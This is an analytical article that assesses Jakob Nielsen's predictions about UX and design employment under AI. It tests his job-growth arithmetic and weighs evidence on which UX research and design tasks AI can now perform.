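# Jakob Nielsen's predictions about UX and design jobs under AI

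## Nielsen and the UX job slump after 2022

User experience (UX) work means finding out what people need from a product and designing one they can use. UX researchers interview people and run usability tests, in which people try tasks with a product while someone records where they get stuck. UX designers decide how the product behaves and looks, including the steps in a booking process, the layout of a screen and often the words on the buttons. Much of the work is on websites, mobile apps and business software, so jobs in the field rise and fall with hiring in the technology industry.

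Jakob Nielsen is a Danish-born usability specialist who helped turn the field into a commercial practice. He founded the "discount usability" movement, which favours quick, cheap rounds of testing and redesign over large studies. One of its methods is heuristic evaluation, in which an expert checks an interface against general design principles with no users present. Nielsen (2023) recalled in *UX Angst of 2023-24* that when he entered the field in 1983, the two largest software companies in Denmark had only one or two UX people each. He later worked at Bell Communications Research and Sun Microsystems, and in 1998 he co-founded the consultancy Nielsen Norman Group with Don Norman. He now publishes through his newer company, UX Tigers, and a Substack newsletter, *Jakob Nielsen on UX*.

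Since 2023 Nielsen has used that newsletter to forecast what AI will do to UX jobs. That year he predicted that the field would keep growing while its work changed. By November 2026 he expected AI to beat people by 2030 at every UX task with a checkable result (Nielsen, 2026, *What UX Tasks Will AI Be Able to Do, and When?*). The information architect Jorge Arango expects far fewer UX jobs to remain. Nielsen Norman Group sees an uneven recovery that favours senior staff and generalists.

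### The case for a correction

*UX Angst of 2023-24* came out on 13 September 2023, after layoffs at Google, Meta and other large technology companies. Nielsen reported that openings on the job site Indeed had fallen 73% in a year for UX researchers and 71% for UX designers, and that UX pay had dropped 11%. He nevertheless called this "a market correction, not an apocalypse", mainly by comparing the market with 2018 instead of 2022.

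If openings in 2018 are set at 100, researcher openings reached 566 in 2022, a rise of 466%. They then fell 73% to about 153 in 2023, still 53% more than in 2018. For designers, Nielsen gave only the end point relative to 2018, which was 23% lower, or 77. Dividing 77 by 0.29, the share left after a 71% fall, puts the 2022 peak at about 266.

| Openings on Indeed (2018 = 100) | 2022 | 2023 | 2023 on Nielsen's long-run growth rate |
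|---|---|---|---|
| UX researchers | 566 | 153 | 173 |
| UX designers | about 266 | 77 | 173 |

The last column compares openings with the growth that Nielsen's own model implies, a comparison he did not make. He holds that the profession triples every decade, which means it grows by a factor of the square root of 3, or 1.73, over five years. In a steadily growing field, openings should rise about as fast as headcount. In 2023, researcher openings were about 12% below that trend and designer openings about 55% below it. This doesn't refute him, because openings can fall below a trend in a bad year and then recover. But designer openings had fallen well below normal, and Nielsen's remark that 23% below 2018 was not that bad a setback ignores the five years of growth expected under his model.

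Nielsen's argument about pay held up better. He argued that the 11% drop only removed a spike from 2022, when companies were hiring frantically, and returned inflation-adjusted salaries to a level that had held for 25 years. He also considered the dot-com crash of 2001 and the recession of 2009, both of which he had lived through, far worse for UX.

### Ten million UX professionals by 2035

Nielsen's optimism about the slump was based on the profession's long-term growth. He wrote that UX had tripled every decade since Bell Labs founded the first UX group in 1945, and he expected it to grow from almost 3 million people in 2023 to 10 million around 2035. The projection is consistent with that rate, since tripling every decade from 3 million in 2023 gives 10 million in about 2034 and about 11.2 million in 2035.

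The rate, however, does not match the history he gives in the same article, which puts the field at about 1,000 people when he started and almost 3 million forty years later. That is growth of about 7.4-fold per decade (3,000^(1/4)). Tripling each decade would have turned 1,000 people into 81,000. Working backwards from 3 million at that rate gives about 37,000 UX professionals in 1983 and about 570 in 1945, when by his account there was a single group at one company.

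Growth may have been very fast early on and since slowed to threefold; Nielsen calls the percentage growth of the 1980s and 1990s impressive. If so, the rate has been falling for decades, and a forecast that keeps it at threefold until 2035 needs a reason why it would stop falling.

The closest the article comes to giving a reason is its description of employers. Nielsen estimated that more than half a million companies had UX staff, and that perhaps 5,000 of them had kept professional UX teams for the 25 years he thinks a company needs to become really good at UX. The other 99% were newer to it, and many had only one or two UX people. He expected them to improve with time. That leaves plenty of room for hiring, but companies could also improve without it. If a company's two UX people each get more done with AI, it may never look for a third.

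In *18 Predictions for 2026*, Nielsen (2026) put the profession at "about 2 million" in January 2026, a third lower than his 2023 figure, and did not explain the difference. On the tripling path, it should have been about 3.9 million by then. He used the number in passing, to estimate how many practitioners understand AI products, so he most likely counted more loosely or defined the profession more narrowly. He would presumably have mentioned it if a million people had really left in little over two years.

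Either way, the 10 million forecast looks unlikely to come true. If the total starts at 2 million in January 2026 and triples every decade, it will be about 5.4 million at the start of 2035 and won't reach 10 million until 2040. Reaching 10 million by 2035 would take growth of about 20% a year, while tripling every decade takes only 11.6%.

Official US projections are lower still. The Bureau of Labor Statistics expects jobs for web developers and digital designers to grow 7% between 2024 and 2034, according to Coursera, which sells online courses. That group is broader than UX and covers only one country, and much of the growth Nielsen predicts could happen elsewhere. Still, if US UX jobs grow at a similar rate, other countries would have to add a lot of jobs for the total to grow 200% in a decade.

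### The boom forecast for 2025

Nielsen expected AI to create the next wave of UX jobs, because companies would need researchers and designers to make their AI products usable. But he thought most executives would take a year or two to notice this need, so for 2024 he predicted only some renewed hiring, mostly for traditional work, with pay flat or slightly down. "I expect the AI-driven UX boom to happen in 2025", Nielsen wrote, and added that he could be wrong about the year. He cited a Silicon Valley maxim, named after the futurist Paul Saffo, about not mistaking a clear view for a short distance. He also predicted that when the boom came, employers would struggle to find anyone with two years' experience of designing for AI.

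The less dramatic part of Nielsen's forecast held up well. Layoffs and hiring freezes lasted into early 2024 and the market began to stabilise late that year, according to thehuman2ai's *Nielsen Norman Group* (2026), a summary of the consultancy's annual review of the field.

The boom did not come in 2025. In March, the newsletter in which Nielsen had predicted it carried an item on a modest drop in UX salaries and an article on declining returns from UX design work. By September, he was covering AI-related job losses among young staff. In January 2026, Nielsen wrote that junior jobs had begun to disappear in 2025 and that he expected this to continue for traditional junior UX staff.

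In January 2026 Nielsen complained that the leading AI labs, where demand for AI design should have appeared early, still had no strong UX teams and did no foundational user research. He predicted that at least one of them would change course during the year. But he also estimated that a team of fewer than 100 talented people would be enough to make a lab a leader in UX, and hiring on that scale would hardly affect employment in a profession of 2 million.

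One part of the forecast has partly come true. Employers now want the AI experience that Nielsen had told people to acquire, but the job market is weak. In July 2026 he reported that listings for junior user researchers were dwindling and that senior researchers needed AI experience to get hired. The forecast was wrong about 2025, but Nielsen had hedged about the year, so a boom in 2027 or 2028 could still prove the general idea right.

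### The market in 2025 and 2026

In Nielsen Norman Group's January 2026 review, *State of UX 2026*, Kate Moran, Raluca Budiu, Sarah Gibbons and colleagues recalled that UX had "felt like it was on trial" a year earlier and described the job market as stabilising but still competitive. Senior and generalist positions were recovering faster than entry-level ones, as thehuman2ai reports, and the consultancy regarded this as a lasting shift, with employers wanting more breadth and judgment from each person they hire.

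The most direct evidence from later in 2026 is worse. Rachitsky's *State of the tech job market* (2026) combined data on openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide with US hiring figures from a database that tracks 124 million professionals. In November he reported that design was at a record low, demand for engineers had stalled and product managers were doing well.

Software and data workers also faced a shortage of openings. Fortune (2026) reported that in April 2026, US postings on Indeed were 29% below their pre-pandemic level for software developers and 38% below it for data and analytics jobs. In Dezeen's *Architects and designers moving into UX, say recruiters*, Nick Grantham of the recruitment agency Zebra People said that the supply of UX candidates far exceeded demand, and another recruiter said that companies typically hired only at mid and senior level.

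Companies that sell tools to designers have published more cheerful numbers:

- US postings for creative professionals rose 8% between September 2025 and April 2026, according to Adobe's *The Future of Creative Work*. That category takes in far more than UX.
- In a 2026 hiring study by Figma, which makes interface design software, 56% of hiring managers reported rising demand for senior designers and 25% for juniors. Rossul's *The Mid-Career UX Squeeze*, an article on a design agency's blog, relays these figures. It adds that 82% of design leaders said their organisation's need for designers had grown or held steady, though only 20% thought the hiring market was improving.
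- Over a third of the researchers in UserTesting's *Navigating the Turbulence* had won promotions or a wider remit. More than half of the respondents were senior, and a survey like this mostly reaches people who still work in the field.

These results conflict with Rachitsky's less than they seem to. "Held steady" can describe a market that fell by 71% and stayed down. A manager can need a designer but lack the budget to hire one. The Figma figures also show the same gap between senior and junior staff that Nielsen Norman Group and the recruiters describe.

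### Cyclical and structural causes

Nielsen's explanation fits the first fall well. According to *Why is the UX Job Market Such a Mess Right Now?* by Center Centre, a UX school, UX jobs were easy to get from the early 2000s until late 2022. ChatGPT came out only at the end of November 2022, and the AI tools of early 2023 probably couldn't have eliminated seven in ten UX openings within months. A hiring binge followed by higher interest rates could easily have caused a drop that large.

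Over-hiring is a weaker explanation for the three years since, because a correction should end once companies have shed their excess staff. Poleg (2026), in *Are You Unhired or Unfired?*, compared headcount at nine leading software companies with what each company's earlier relationship between revenue and staff would predict. The companies had over-hired only slightly in 2022 and had offset it by the end of 2023. By the end of 2025, they employed about 185,000 fewer people than the old pattern implied, a shortfall of 16%. They are therefore unlikely to still be correcting for over-hiring in 2022, but the gap doesn't identify a cause, since revenue can grow faster than headcount for reasons unrelated to AI, such as higher prices.

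Rachitsky's split between product managers and designers is also hard to explain as cyclical. The same companies often employ both and face the same interest rates, so a general squeeze on technology spending should hurt both. Design work in particular seems to have changed, or at least employers think it has. AI is an obvious possible cause. It now saves UX practitioners time on nearly every task, according to Nielsen Norman Group's 2026 survey *AI in UX*, although unreliable output and inflated expectations reduce the gains.

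There is a similar shortfall across US office work. In November 2026 the Burning Glass Institute, which studies labour markets, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by the former commerce secretary Gina Raimondo, estimated that the country had about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than the 33.4 million predicted from growth between 2005 and 2019. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports that white-collar employment had fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. The researchers' main finding was that the shortfall came from employers hiring fewer people rather than from layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the entry-level share of job postings in the year to June 2026 was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average, while in the economy as a whole it hardly changed.

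That fits what has happened to junior UX staff, though a hiring freeze hurts newcomers first whatever its cause. The size of the gap also depends heavily on which trend line is used. In *Three Million Missing Jobs*, Levanon, the Burning Glass Institute's chief economist, extended the 1.9% annual growth of 2015 to 2019 and estimated that roughly 3 million jobs were missing.

Employment in the core white-collar industries peaked in November 2022 and had fallen 1.9% by early 2026, according to Axios' *The office job decline may solve a mystery of the 2020s economy* (2026). Output in those industries kept growing, so weak demand for what office workers produce cannot fully explain the decline. Companies were getting more done with fewer people, but how much of that is due to AI is much less clear. The researchers at Burning Glass and RAISE US caution that higher interest rates and the unwinding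 of pandemic-era hiring may account for part of the gap between output and employment. SIEPR's *What is really happening to jobs?*, a brief from Stanford's economic policy institute, concludes that AI's effect on overall employment is likely small, though new graduates' difficulty in finding work may be partly due to AI.

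## Smaller teams, fewer specialists and more generalists

In February 2024, Nielsen predicted fewer specialised UX firms and corporate departments but more UX jobs (Nielsen, 2024). That spring, he explained how both could happen at once.

### One person for the whole process

*Commodification and Pancaking of UX* (Nielsen, 2024), published on 10 April, estimated that AI already made knowledge workers about 40% more productive. Nielsen expected UX staff to become twice as productive within ten years and AI to narrow skill gaps. The ideal UX employee used to be "T-shaped", with one deep skill and a little knowledge of the rest. If AI can make a researcher's visual design and a designer's interview questions decent, one person can take a project from the first interview to the finished screen. Nielsen calls such a person a UX unicorn.

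There was already good evidence that AI helps weaker performers most. In a 2023 experiment with 758 management consultants, the bottom half improved by 43% with AI and the top half by 17%, as Nielsen later recounted in *AI Turns Competence into a Commodity* (2026). The same article describes a 2025 experiment at Procter & Gamble that comes closer to testing the unicorn idea. Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Karim Lakhani and colleagues gave 776 professionals real product-development problems, and people working alone with AI did as well as two-person teams without it. With AI, both technical and commercial staff wrote proposals that balanced technical and commercial concerns. But the participants produced only proposals, so the experiment doesn't show whether one person with AI could also run the research, design the screens and fix the problems found in testing.

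Nielsen argued that unicorns have another advantage, because communication overhead disappears when one person does everything. He thought UX people wasted half their time getting colleagues to take notice of their findings, and that a unicorn would save this time too. The second saving is doubtful, since a unicorn replaces other UX people but still has to convince developers and managers.

### Cheap UX and flat departments

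If productivity doubles, a given piece of UX work costs half as much, so Nielsen expected more companies to buy it. He called this commodification and welcomed it, even though he had charged very high consulting fees during the dot-com bubble. He thought most products gain far more from going from no UX to adequate UX than from adequate to superb. He expected the number of companies doing UX to grow by several orders of magnitude over 30 years.

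A thousandfold increase would turn Nielsen's 2023 estimate of half a million companies with UX staff into 500 million. If the UX profession tripled every decade, it would grow 27-fold in 30 years, from 3 million people to 81 million, so most of those companies could not employ a UX professional. Companies without one would have to buy UX from outside or leave it to staff with other jobs.

Nielsen's case study was Fidelity Investments, a US brokerage with about 61,000 employees. Jen Cardello's research operations team there trained over 300 people from outside user research to run unmoderated usability tests, in which software conducts the session. They ran over 600 studies, or only about two each. Nielsen, who calls this "amateurizing", agreed that it made nobody an expert, but argued that simple tests don't need an expert and that Fidelity still had researchers for harder problems.

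The case shows that a large company can get non-specialists to do research, but not how many of the 600 studies were sound or whether any improved a product. Cardello was Fidelity's senior vice president of UX research, so the work depended on the kind of central department and senior post that Nielsen expected companies to abolish.

Nielsen calls that change "pancaking". Companies would spread their UX staff thinly across product teams and cut most UX directors and vice presidents, keeping a few managers where one product needs a large UX team. Ambitious designers would advance by taking responsibility for more of the design. A junior designer might start with an icon, progress to a dialog box and then a whole application, and eventually become a "UX architect" in charge of the company's design system.

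As early evidence, Nielsen (2024) noted in *Peak Programmer ≠ Peak UX* that pay for senior UX leaders had fallen about 20% since 2022, compared with 11% for other UX staff. Later evidence is suggestive but thin. The coach who writes the newsletter uxmentor said in *What I'm Seeing in UX Leadership Right Now* that four of five clients now reported to the product organisation instead of a design vice president. Among respondents to UserTesting's survey who didn't have a UX researcher title, 63% used to have one, which suggests that research skills are moving into other roles.

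Nielsen also expected mid-sized UX consultancies to vanish. In his account, they win contracts with a famous expert and then send less experienced people to do the work, and clients accept this because they have no experts of their own. He thought they would have no reason to accept it once in-house teams were cheap and good. He expected the surviving firms to be mass producers of inexpensive websites for dentists and restaurants, and boutiques of one to five top experts. He noted that the design agency IDEO had already shrunk by half, but this happened during a general slump in UX hiring and may have had little to do with AI or better in-house teams.

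### The project team of 2034

In *Peak Programmer ≠ Peak UX*, published on 9 May 2024, Nielsen expected UX work to become three times as productive in ten years and software development ten times. The April article had forecast only a doubling for UX. The difference comes from team size. He expected individual UX staff to become twice as productive and individual developers four times, with smaller teams accounting for the rest of the gains.

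His figures nearly support this. He estimated that 100 programmers need 16 managers and executives and produce only about five times as much as 10 programmers. Ten programmers who each work four times as fast would produce 80% of what the 100 did, so output per head would rise eightfold instead of tenfold. If UX teams lose efficiency with size at the same rate, cutting a team from 15 to 5 while doubling individual productivity would raise output per head by a factor of about 2.8, close to his figure of 3. His starting assumptions are much less certain, because the 40% figure came from studies of other office workers using GPT-4-class models, and Nielsen acknowledged that nobody had measured UX staff in controlled experiments.

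He then described a typical project team before and after AI, at companies that already do UX reasonably well. The last two columns below show what the forecast implies for total jobs.

| Role | Team in 2023 | Team in 2034 | Jobs with 2× the projects | Jobs with 4× the projects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User researchers | 2 | 10 | 10× | 20× |
| UX designers | 10 | 20 | 4× | 8× |
| All UX staff | 12 | 30 | 5× | 10× |
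| Developers | 88 | under 22 | under 0.5× | under 1× |

Nielsen expected UX to grow from 12% of the team to about 58%, because once software is cheap to build, every product will have every feature, and companies will compete on choosing the right things to build and making them pleasant to use. Since each person would also be three times as productive, a project would get 15 times as much user research as before and 6 times as much design.

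Nielsen said that the smaller teams wouldn't cause unemployment, because companies would start more than twice as many projects. With twice as many projects, the total number of jobs would stay about the same, but developer jobs would halve and UX jobs would rise fivefold. Keeping every developer employed would take more than four times as many projects, which would increase UX jobs more than tenfold. From almost 3 million UX professionals in 2023, the number would grow to about 30 million in 2034, three times Nielsen's forecast for 2035.

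The same article also gives a simpler explanation of how UX jobs could grow. If the world makes 10 times as much software and UX staff become 3 times as productive, it needs about 3.3 times as many UX staff to maintain current quality. The number of developers stays the same because they become 10 times as productive. This fits Nielsen's claim that 2024 was probably the year of "Peak Programmer", and the UX profession would grow from 3 million to 10 million people, almost exactly as he had forecast earlier. This scenario is the more plausible of the two, but it leaves out the large increase in research and polish per product that he was hoping for.

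### Whether demand can outrun productivity

The number of UX jobs equals the amount of UX work companies want divided by the amount one person can do, so employment grows only if demand rises faster than productivity. If productivity triples between 2023 and 2034, demand has to grow by 10.5% a year to keep the number of jobs constant. For demand to increase tenfold over the same period, it would have to grow by 23% a year.

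The forecast is just as sensitive to productivity. If UX staff became 10 times as productive, like developers, tenfold demand would create no new UX jobs. Nielsen gave three reasons why AI helps programmers more: their work is more mentally demanding, early AI consisted mostly of language models, which suit a language task like programming, and programmers cope better with badly designed AI tools. The last two reasons depend on the AI products of 2024 and should weaken as the products improve. If AI beats people at every UX task whose results can be checked by 2030, as Nielsen now expects, a threefold productivity gain by 2034 looks far too low.

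Jorge Arango expects generative AI to leave "far fewer jobs" in UX design. He doesn't dispute the move to generalists. He considers specialisation a virtue of the industrial age and tells students to learn human psychology, basic economics and systems thinking, which will stay useful whatever the tools. So he and Nielsen differ mainly about how much paid UX work there will be for people. Arango doesn't estimate the job losses or discuss whether more people would buy design if it were cheaper.

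Nielsen thought the need for UX work was endless because computers were still unacceptably hard to use. But by March 2025 he was writing about declining returns from UX design, because companies had already fixed the easiest problems. The two views are compatible if most of the unmet need is at companies that have done little UX work. But then growth depends on the companies with the least experience of paying for UX work, and they can now get a passable design from an AI tool.

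Freelance hiring gives some idea of what happens when AI makes competent work cheap, and the pattern looks much like the commodification Nielsen described. Auyon Siddiq and Niuniu Zhang of UCLA analysed 2.26 million contracts on the freelance marketplace Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026. Freelancers with better credentials, reputations and profiles used to have a clear edge in getting hired, UCLA Anderson Review reports. In the kinds of work most exposed to AI, that edge shrank by 6.2% after ChatGPT's release and by 10.3% by early 2026. Business also shifted towards cheaper freelancers.

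The freelancers did not see the extra demand. Contracts in the most exposed work fell 7.0% relative to unexposed work, according to Nielsen's account of the study. Demand for text and translations may well have grown, with clients using AI to produce them instead of hiring freelancers. Web and mobile design was only in the middle of the exposure scale, but that scale dates from early 2023, before design tools could generate whole interfaces.

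Evidence from companies that use AI heavily is more encouraging. In *UX Roundup* on 20 July 2026, Nielsen reported that heavy AI use increases a company's hiring. Fortune's *AI is changing work faster than the data can keep up* (2026) cites a researcher who found that many firms that adopted AI were already growing fast and grew even faster afterwards. But a company can grow by taking customers from its competitors, so this doesn't establish that overall employment rises, and neither finding is specific to UX staff.

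Even if companies pay more for deciding what to build, as Nielsen expects, UX staff may not get that work. Product managers also make that decision, and his three-role team does not include them.

### The case for keeping specialists

*The Return of the UX Generalist*, from Nielsen Norman Group, which Nielsen co-founded, also predicts a shift towards generalists. It expects AI to widen what each person can do and make deep specialisation less rewarding for most people. It thinks companies will choose generalists because they are "cheap, fast, and good enough", and that this will usually be acceptable because a mediocre design, unlike a mediocre bridge, rarely causes a catastrophe. Its example is the branding company Landor, whose old job description for an insights director was mostly about research methods, while a newer director's job combines data analysis, business consulting, financial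 modelling and brand strategy.

But the consultancy rejects the idea of a "unicorn" who can do every UX job expertly. It expects dedicated researchers, designers and content strategists to remain, especially in government, complex business software and large companies with advanced UX teams. Specialists know techniques that generalists don't, and in critical situations they catch problems that generalists would miss. The consultancy also judged that AI tools were not yet reliable enough to let an unskilled generalist replace a mid-level specialist. It warned people early in their careers against becoming a company's only UX practitioner, because they would have nobody to learn from. This is a problem for Nielsen's model, in which many more companies would have one UX person or a very small team.

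UXmatters' *Future Proofing Your UX Skills* (2025), an analysis of 15,000 UX job ads, found that employers wanted people who could bridge disciplines and connect design to business goals, which fits Nielsen's prediction of more generalists. UX Design Institute's *The UX job market in 2026* cites a recruiter's survey in which many organisations were moving from large teams of generalist designers to smaller, more specialised ones. That supports his prediction of smaller teams but not the shift to generalists.

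Nielsen (2026) reported in *UX Roundup* on 17 July that Brian Utesch, head of UX research at Cisco IT, had counted 1,593 advertisements for UX researchers in June and July 2026. Two thirds of the ads were for senior staff or above, and only 10% were open to people early in their careers. Usability testing appeared in 67% and interviews in half, so the traditional specialist's job still exists and still involves much the same methods. AI appeared in 35%, up from 10% in 2024, but employers asked for the skills to build AI products 81% more often than for the ability to use AI tools in research. Those tools are supposed to turn researchers into generalists. Utesch looked only for researcher jobs, so his count would miss any that companies had already merged into broader roles.

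In *UX design meets GenAI*, Honorato, Clemente and Sosa studied 76 UX job advertisements in Singapore that mentioned AI, collected from LinkedIn between August and October 2025. They found 35 references to skills in designing AI-based products and 34 to skills in using AI for design work. They concluded that companies were still largely experimenting with AI in their design process, so it is early to expect many jobs built around it.

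### Accessibility

Accessibility, the work of making products usable for disabled people, is the hardest work to leave to generalists. It requires knowledge of screen readers and other assistive technology, and testing with people whose needs differ widely. A small mistake can make a product unusable for someone, so "good enough" work is riskier here than elsewhere.

In *Accessibility Has Failed*, published on 29 February 2024, Nielsen (2024) argued that 30 years of accessibility work had left computers slow and unpleasant for disabled users. He said few companies could afford to test with people with every kind of disability, so most ignored the problem or did the minimum to pass a checklist. Blind users also had to listen to a linear reading of a screen designed for sighted people. He proposed that AI generate a fresh interface for each user, which for a blind person would be a concise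 spoken one. He expected this in "maybe 5 years or so", or about 2029, with UX designers writing the rules that the AI follows. But he thought existing methods could serve elderly people and those with low literacy well.

The reaction was furious. Eric Bailey listed about 20 responses under a short post insulting Nielsen. Hidde de Vries, in *Jakob Nielsen's problematic claims about accessibility*, objected that there was no evidence that the technology could do this or that disabled people wanted it, while testing with users and following existing web accessibility guidelines were known to be possible. He also quoted Léonie Watson, a blind accessibility specialist, who wrote that generative AI "barely understands accessibility". Adrian Roselli, in *Jakob Has Jumped the Shark*, pointed out that the system would have to detect each user's disability. He also called it a paradox that the system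 would have to learn from the field Nielsen says has failed.

Roselli's paradox is weaker than it sounds, because accessibility specialists can know what works even if most companies don't pay for it, and an AI system could learn from that knowledge. Matt May's objection in *We need to talk about Jakob* is more damaging. He argued that executives hostile to accessibility could use the forecast as an excuse to postpone the work. This would harm disabled people even if Nielsen is right, because they would have to use worse products until the new interfaces arrived.

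The critics accept that AI can help. In *AI accessibility and fiction*, de Vries cites Watson's observation that language models have "effectively made any image on the Web accessible to blind people". Companies can use AI this way and still design accessibly. Nielsen's proposal would also need specialists. Someone has to know what makes a spoken interface good and check with blind users that the AI's version meets that standard, and a generalist with an AI tool is poorly placed to do either.

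### Why experts may gain the most

The 2024 argument depends on AI helping weaker performers catch up. In July 2026, Nielsen predicted that agentic AI, which carries out long tasks with little supervision, would instead widen the gap between weaker and stronger performers. He labelled this speculation. He reasoned that when AI produces the work, people are left to decide what it should make and which results to keep, and experienced people are better at both.

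As evidence, Nielsen cited a study in which Nicholas Otis and colleagues gave 640 Kenyan entrepreneurs access to a GPT-4 business mentor for five months. The average effect on revenue and profit was zero, but the stronger entrepreneurs did roughly 15–20% better and the weaker ones 8–10% worse. Both groups got similar advice but followed different parts of it. Nielsen also cited Anthropic's analysis of 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code. When a session ran into trouble, experts reached a verified success 15% of the time and less-skilled users 4%. The first result is about running a business with a chatbot and the second is observational, so neither proves that AI will affect UX work the same way. However, judging ten plausible designs does look more like choosing among pieces of business advice than like writing a memo.

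If Nielsen is right, small teams still make sense, but staffing them cheaply with novices and amateurs makes less sense. With an agent, a Fidelity employee could run 20 usability studies instead of two and still not recognise a misleading result. Companies would have good reason to pay a few experts well, which fits the job ads' tilt toward senior roles but not the idea of UX as a commodity.

Nielsen also advised UX professionals to specialise in a field such as finance or health. This mostly fits his prediction about generalists, because a unicorn can be broad in UX methods and still know one industry deeply. In May 2024 he had described the in-house staff of the future as "double experts" in UX and their company's business. His view has changed more on who benefits from AI. He expects human judgment to keep its premium through at least 2030 in organisations where goals are political and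 data is ambiguous. He concedes that AI may eventually judge better than experts too, and told readers not to plan their retirement around the premium.

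## Which UX tasks AI will take over, and when

In *Estimating AI's Rate of Progress with UX Design and Research Methods* (October 2025), Nielsen guessed how quickly AI would improve at five kinds of UX work. He still advised companies to involve UX specialists at every stage of a project and to use AI only to speed them up. He planned to check his guesses in 2030 and expected to get one wrong, but he graded them early in *What UX Tasks Will AI Be Able to Do, and When?* (25 November 2026) and gave himself four out of five.

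| Kind of UX work | Predicted progress (2025) | Nielsen's reason | His grade (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conducting interviews, analysing surveys | Fast | The work is purely language | Right |
| Running usability tests, spotting problems | Fast to medium | Users reveal the problems, so AI has nothing to predict | Right |
| Turning known problems into design solutions | Medium | Innovative solutions must fit technical limits, users' context and company goals | Wrong: design came sooner |
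| Heuristic evaluation, judging how severe problems are | Medium to slow | Applying abstract principles to new situations takes judgment | Right |
| Simulating users' detailed behaviour | Slow | AI has no physical experience of the world | Right |

As an exception to the last row, he expected AI to learn quickly which visual designs people find attractive, because he thinks evolution largely determines these preferences.

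Nielsen's 2025 forecast was about how fast AI would improve, and testing that requires measuring AI at least twice. He had proposed a suitable study, in which at least 10 experts and 20 test users would identify the problems in a prototype kept off the internet. Researchers would then test each year's best AI on the prototype for at least three years. The studies he cited in 2026 measured AI only once, so they can show what it does well but not how fast it is improving.

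### Interviews and survey analysis

The best evidence is about interviews. In *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an AI with a synthetic voice interviewed 139 homeowners about windows and doors, while professional moderators interviewed 24 others from the same guide. The AI covered more themes in three of the guide's four parts. Both went about equally deep overall, though the AI went deeper in one part and the professionals in another.

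Twenty-four AI interviews uncovered about 112 distinct customer needs on average, and the 24 human interviews uncovered 109. The AI's main advantage was price, at $33 per interview instead of $163. All 24 interviews would cost about $800 with AI, instead of about $3,900.

The comparison has some weaknesses. The researchers recruited the human-moderated group separately, used a language model to count themes and needs, and studied only one kind of product. The themes also came from the interviewers' own instructions, so working methodically through a list raises the score. People spoke longer to the human moderators (11.3 minutes versus 8.1) and sounded more positive and energetic.

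A small experiment at MeasuringU, a UX research firm, also suggests this, though it had only 20 participants. According to Nielsen, Lucas Plabst and colleagues found that participants did 34% of the talking with an AI moderator and 64% with a human one.

In text chats the pattern reverses. In *Can AI interview?* (2026), Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues randomly assigned 41 university students to an AI or to trained but non-expert interviewers. The AI asked more than twice as many questions and drew out about 65% more text. *AInterviewer* (2026), which describes a similar pilot with students, attributes the extra text to the AI composing questions much faster than people can. The amount of text is therefore weak evidence of an interviewer's skill.

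AI seems to have more trouble following up on unexpected remarks. In his *UX Roundup* of 21 August 2026, Nielsen reported that AI interviewers "mostly failed to probe deeply", three months before he graded this forecast as right. *AI-Conducted Interviews in Empirical Software Engineering* (2026) found a similar weakness in 66 submissions. Participants generally liked the short interviews but had mixed views about the depth of probing. AI can already replace many interviews that follow a fixed guide, but the evidence that it can do so is weaker for exploratory research, where the useful answer may be about something nobody planned to ask.

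For survey analysis, Nielsen relied on *LLMs for Survey Text Analysis* (Bergmann, Gheorghiu and colleagues, 2026), a study in which OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and five people sorted 903 answers from European PhD students into categories. The researchers checked, for every pair of answers, whether the person and the AI had both put them together or both kept them apart. A perfect match would score 1 and random sorting about 0. The average was 0.61 when they sorted answers into detailed codes and 0.54 when they used broader themes.

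The scores behind those averages vary widely across the six questions. The two questions with the most answers, together over half of the 903, scored only 0.44 and 0.35 for codes. Weighting each question by its number of answers lowers the average from 0.61 to 0.56. Only one person coded each question, so the study cannot show whether two people would have agreed any better. The coders said that the AI's categories reflected their own and that they would support using it again. "Right" is a reasonable grade here, but Bergmann and colleagues recommend using AI to support human judgment, not replace it.

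### Usability tests

There is much less evidence for the second grade. Nielsen reports that Jim Lewis and Jeff Sauro of MeasuringU gave two AI models the video of one usability-test session. Each model found three of the four problems a veteran researcher had found, but one model also raised six false alarms. If the researcher's list was complete, two thirds of that model's nine reports were wrong.

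Some of the false alarms could be real problems that the researcher missed. Experts often find different problems in the same design, which is why Nielsen's proposed study pooled the judgment of at least 10. Nielsen also warned readers not to rely on the exact numbers. The result fits "fast to medium" progress, but it fits "medium" equally well. The models also only watched a recording, while the forecast included running the session.

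### Design

Nielsen marked his design forecast wrong because he had predicted that AI design would arrive after AI analysis, and it arrived first. His evidence included *Design Creativity Bench* (Rusia, Bhole and colleagues, 2026), a paper by employees of Kombai, a company that sells AI design tools. It tested 15 AI models on 160 briefs for screens such as dashboards and settings pages. The best model met 99.2% of the briefs' yes-or-no criteria, human designs met 98.0%, and the weakest model met 93.4%.

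He may have judged his forecast too harshly. It concerned finding effective solutions to known usability problems, and he had singled out "truly innovative solutions" as the part likely to lag. Kombai's test started from a written brief. It checked such things as whether a screen had the requested content, the necessary controls and correct totals, and users didn't try out the designs.

The human designs were also much more varied. Rusia and colleagues scored the difference between two designs from 0 to 1. For the same brief, designs by two different AI models scored 0.59, while a human design and an AI design scored 0.76. When a brief kept its purpose but moved to another industry, a model's two designs differed by 0.58 on average and the two human designs by 0.90. The second comparison may exaggerate the human advantage, because different designers could have made the two human versions.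 The researchers also didn't ask the models for variety.

AI is still worse at designing from user research than from a clear brief. In Nielsen Norman Group's *Can AI Generate Good Designs from Raw User Data?*, published in November 2026, Megan Chan and Rachel Banawa found that AI made better designs from synthesised findings and recommendations than from raw user comments alone, though another AI could supply that synthesis. Nielsen noted in his August roundup that AI interface tools break a quarter of their design promises. His original view that design synthesis would trail analysis is still defensible, even though AI can now turn a clear brief into a competent screen about as reliably as a designer.

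### Expert reviews and simulated users

There is little evidence either way on heuristic evaluation. In *UXBench* (2026), people compared critiques of interfaces written by different AI models. Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 won 91% of its comparisons on visual design but only 44% on onboarding screens, which introduce new users to a product. AI reviewers are evidently uneven, but the benchmark compares them only with each other, not with human experts.

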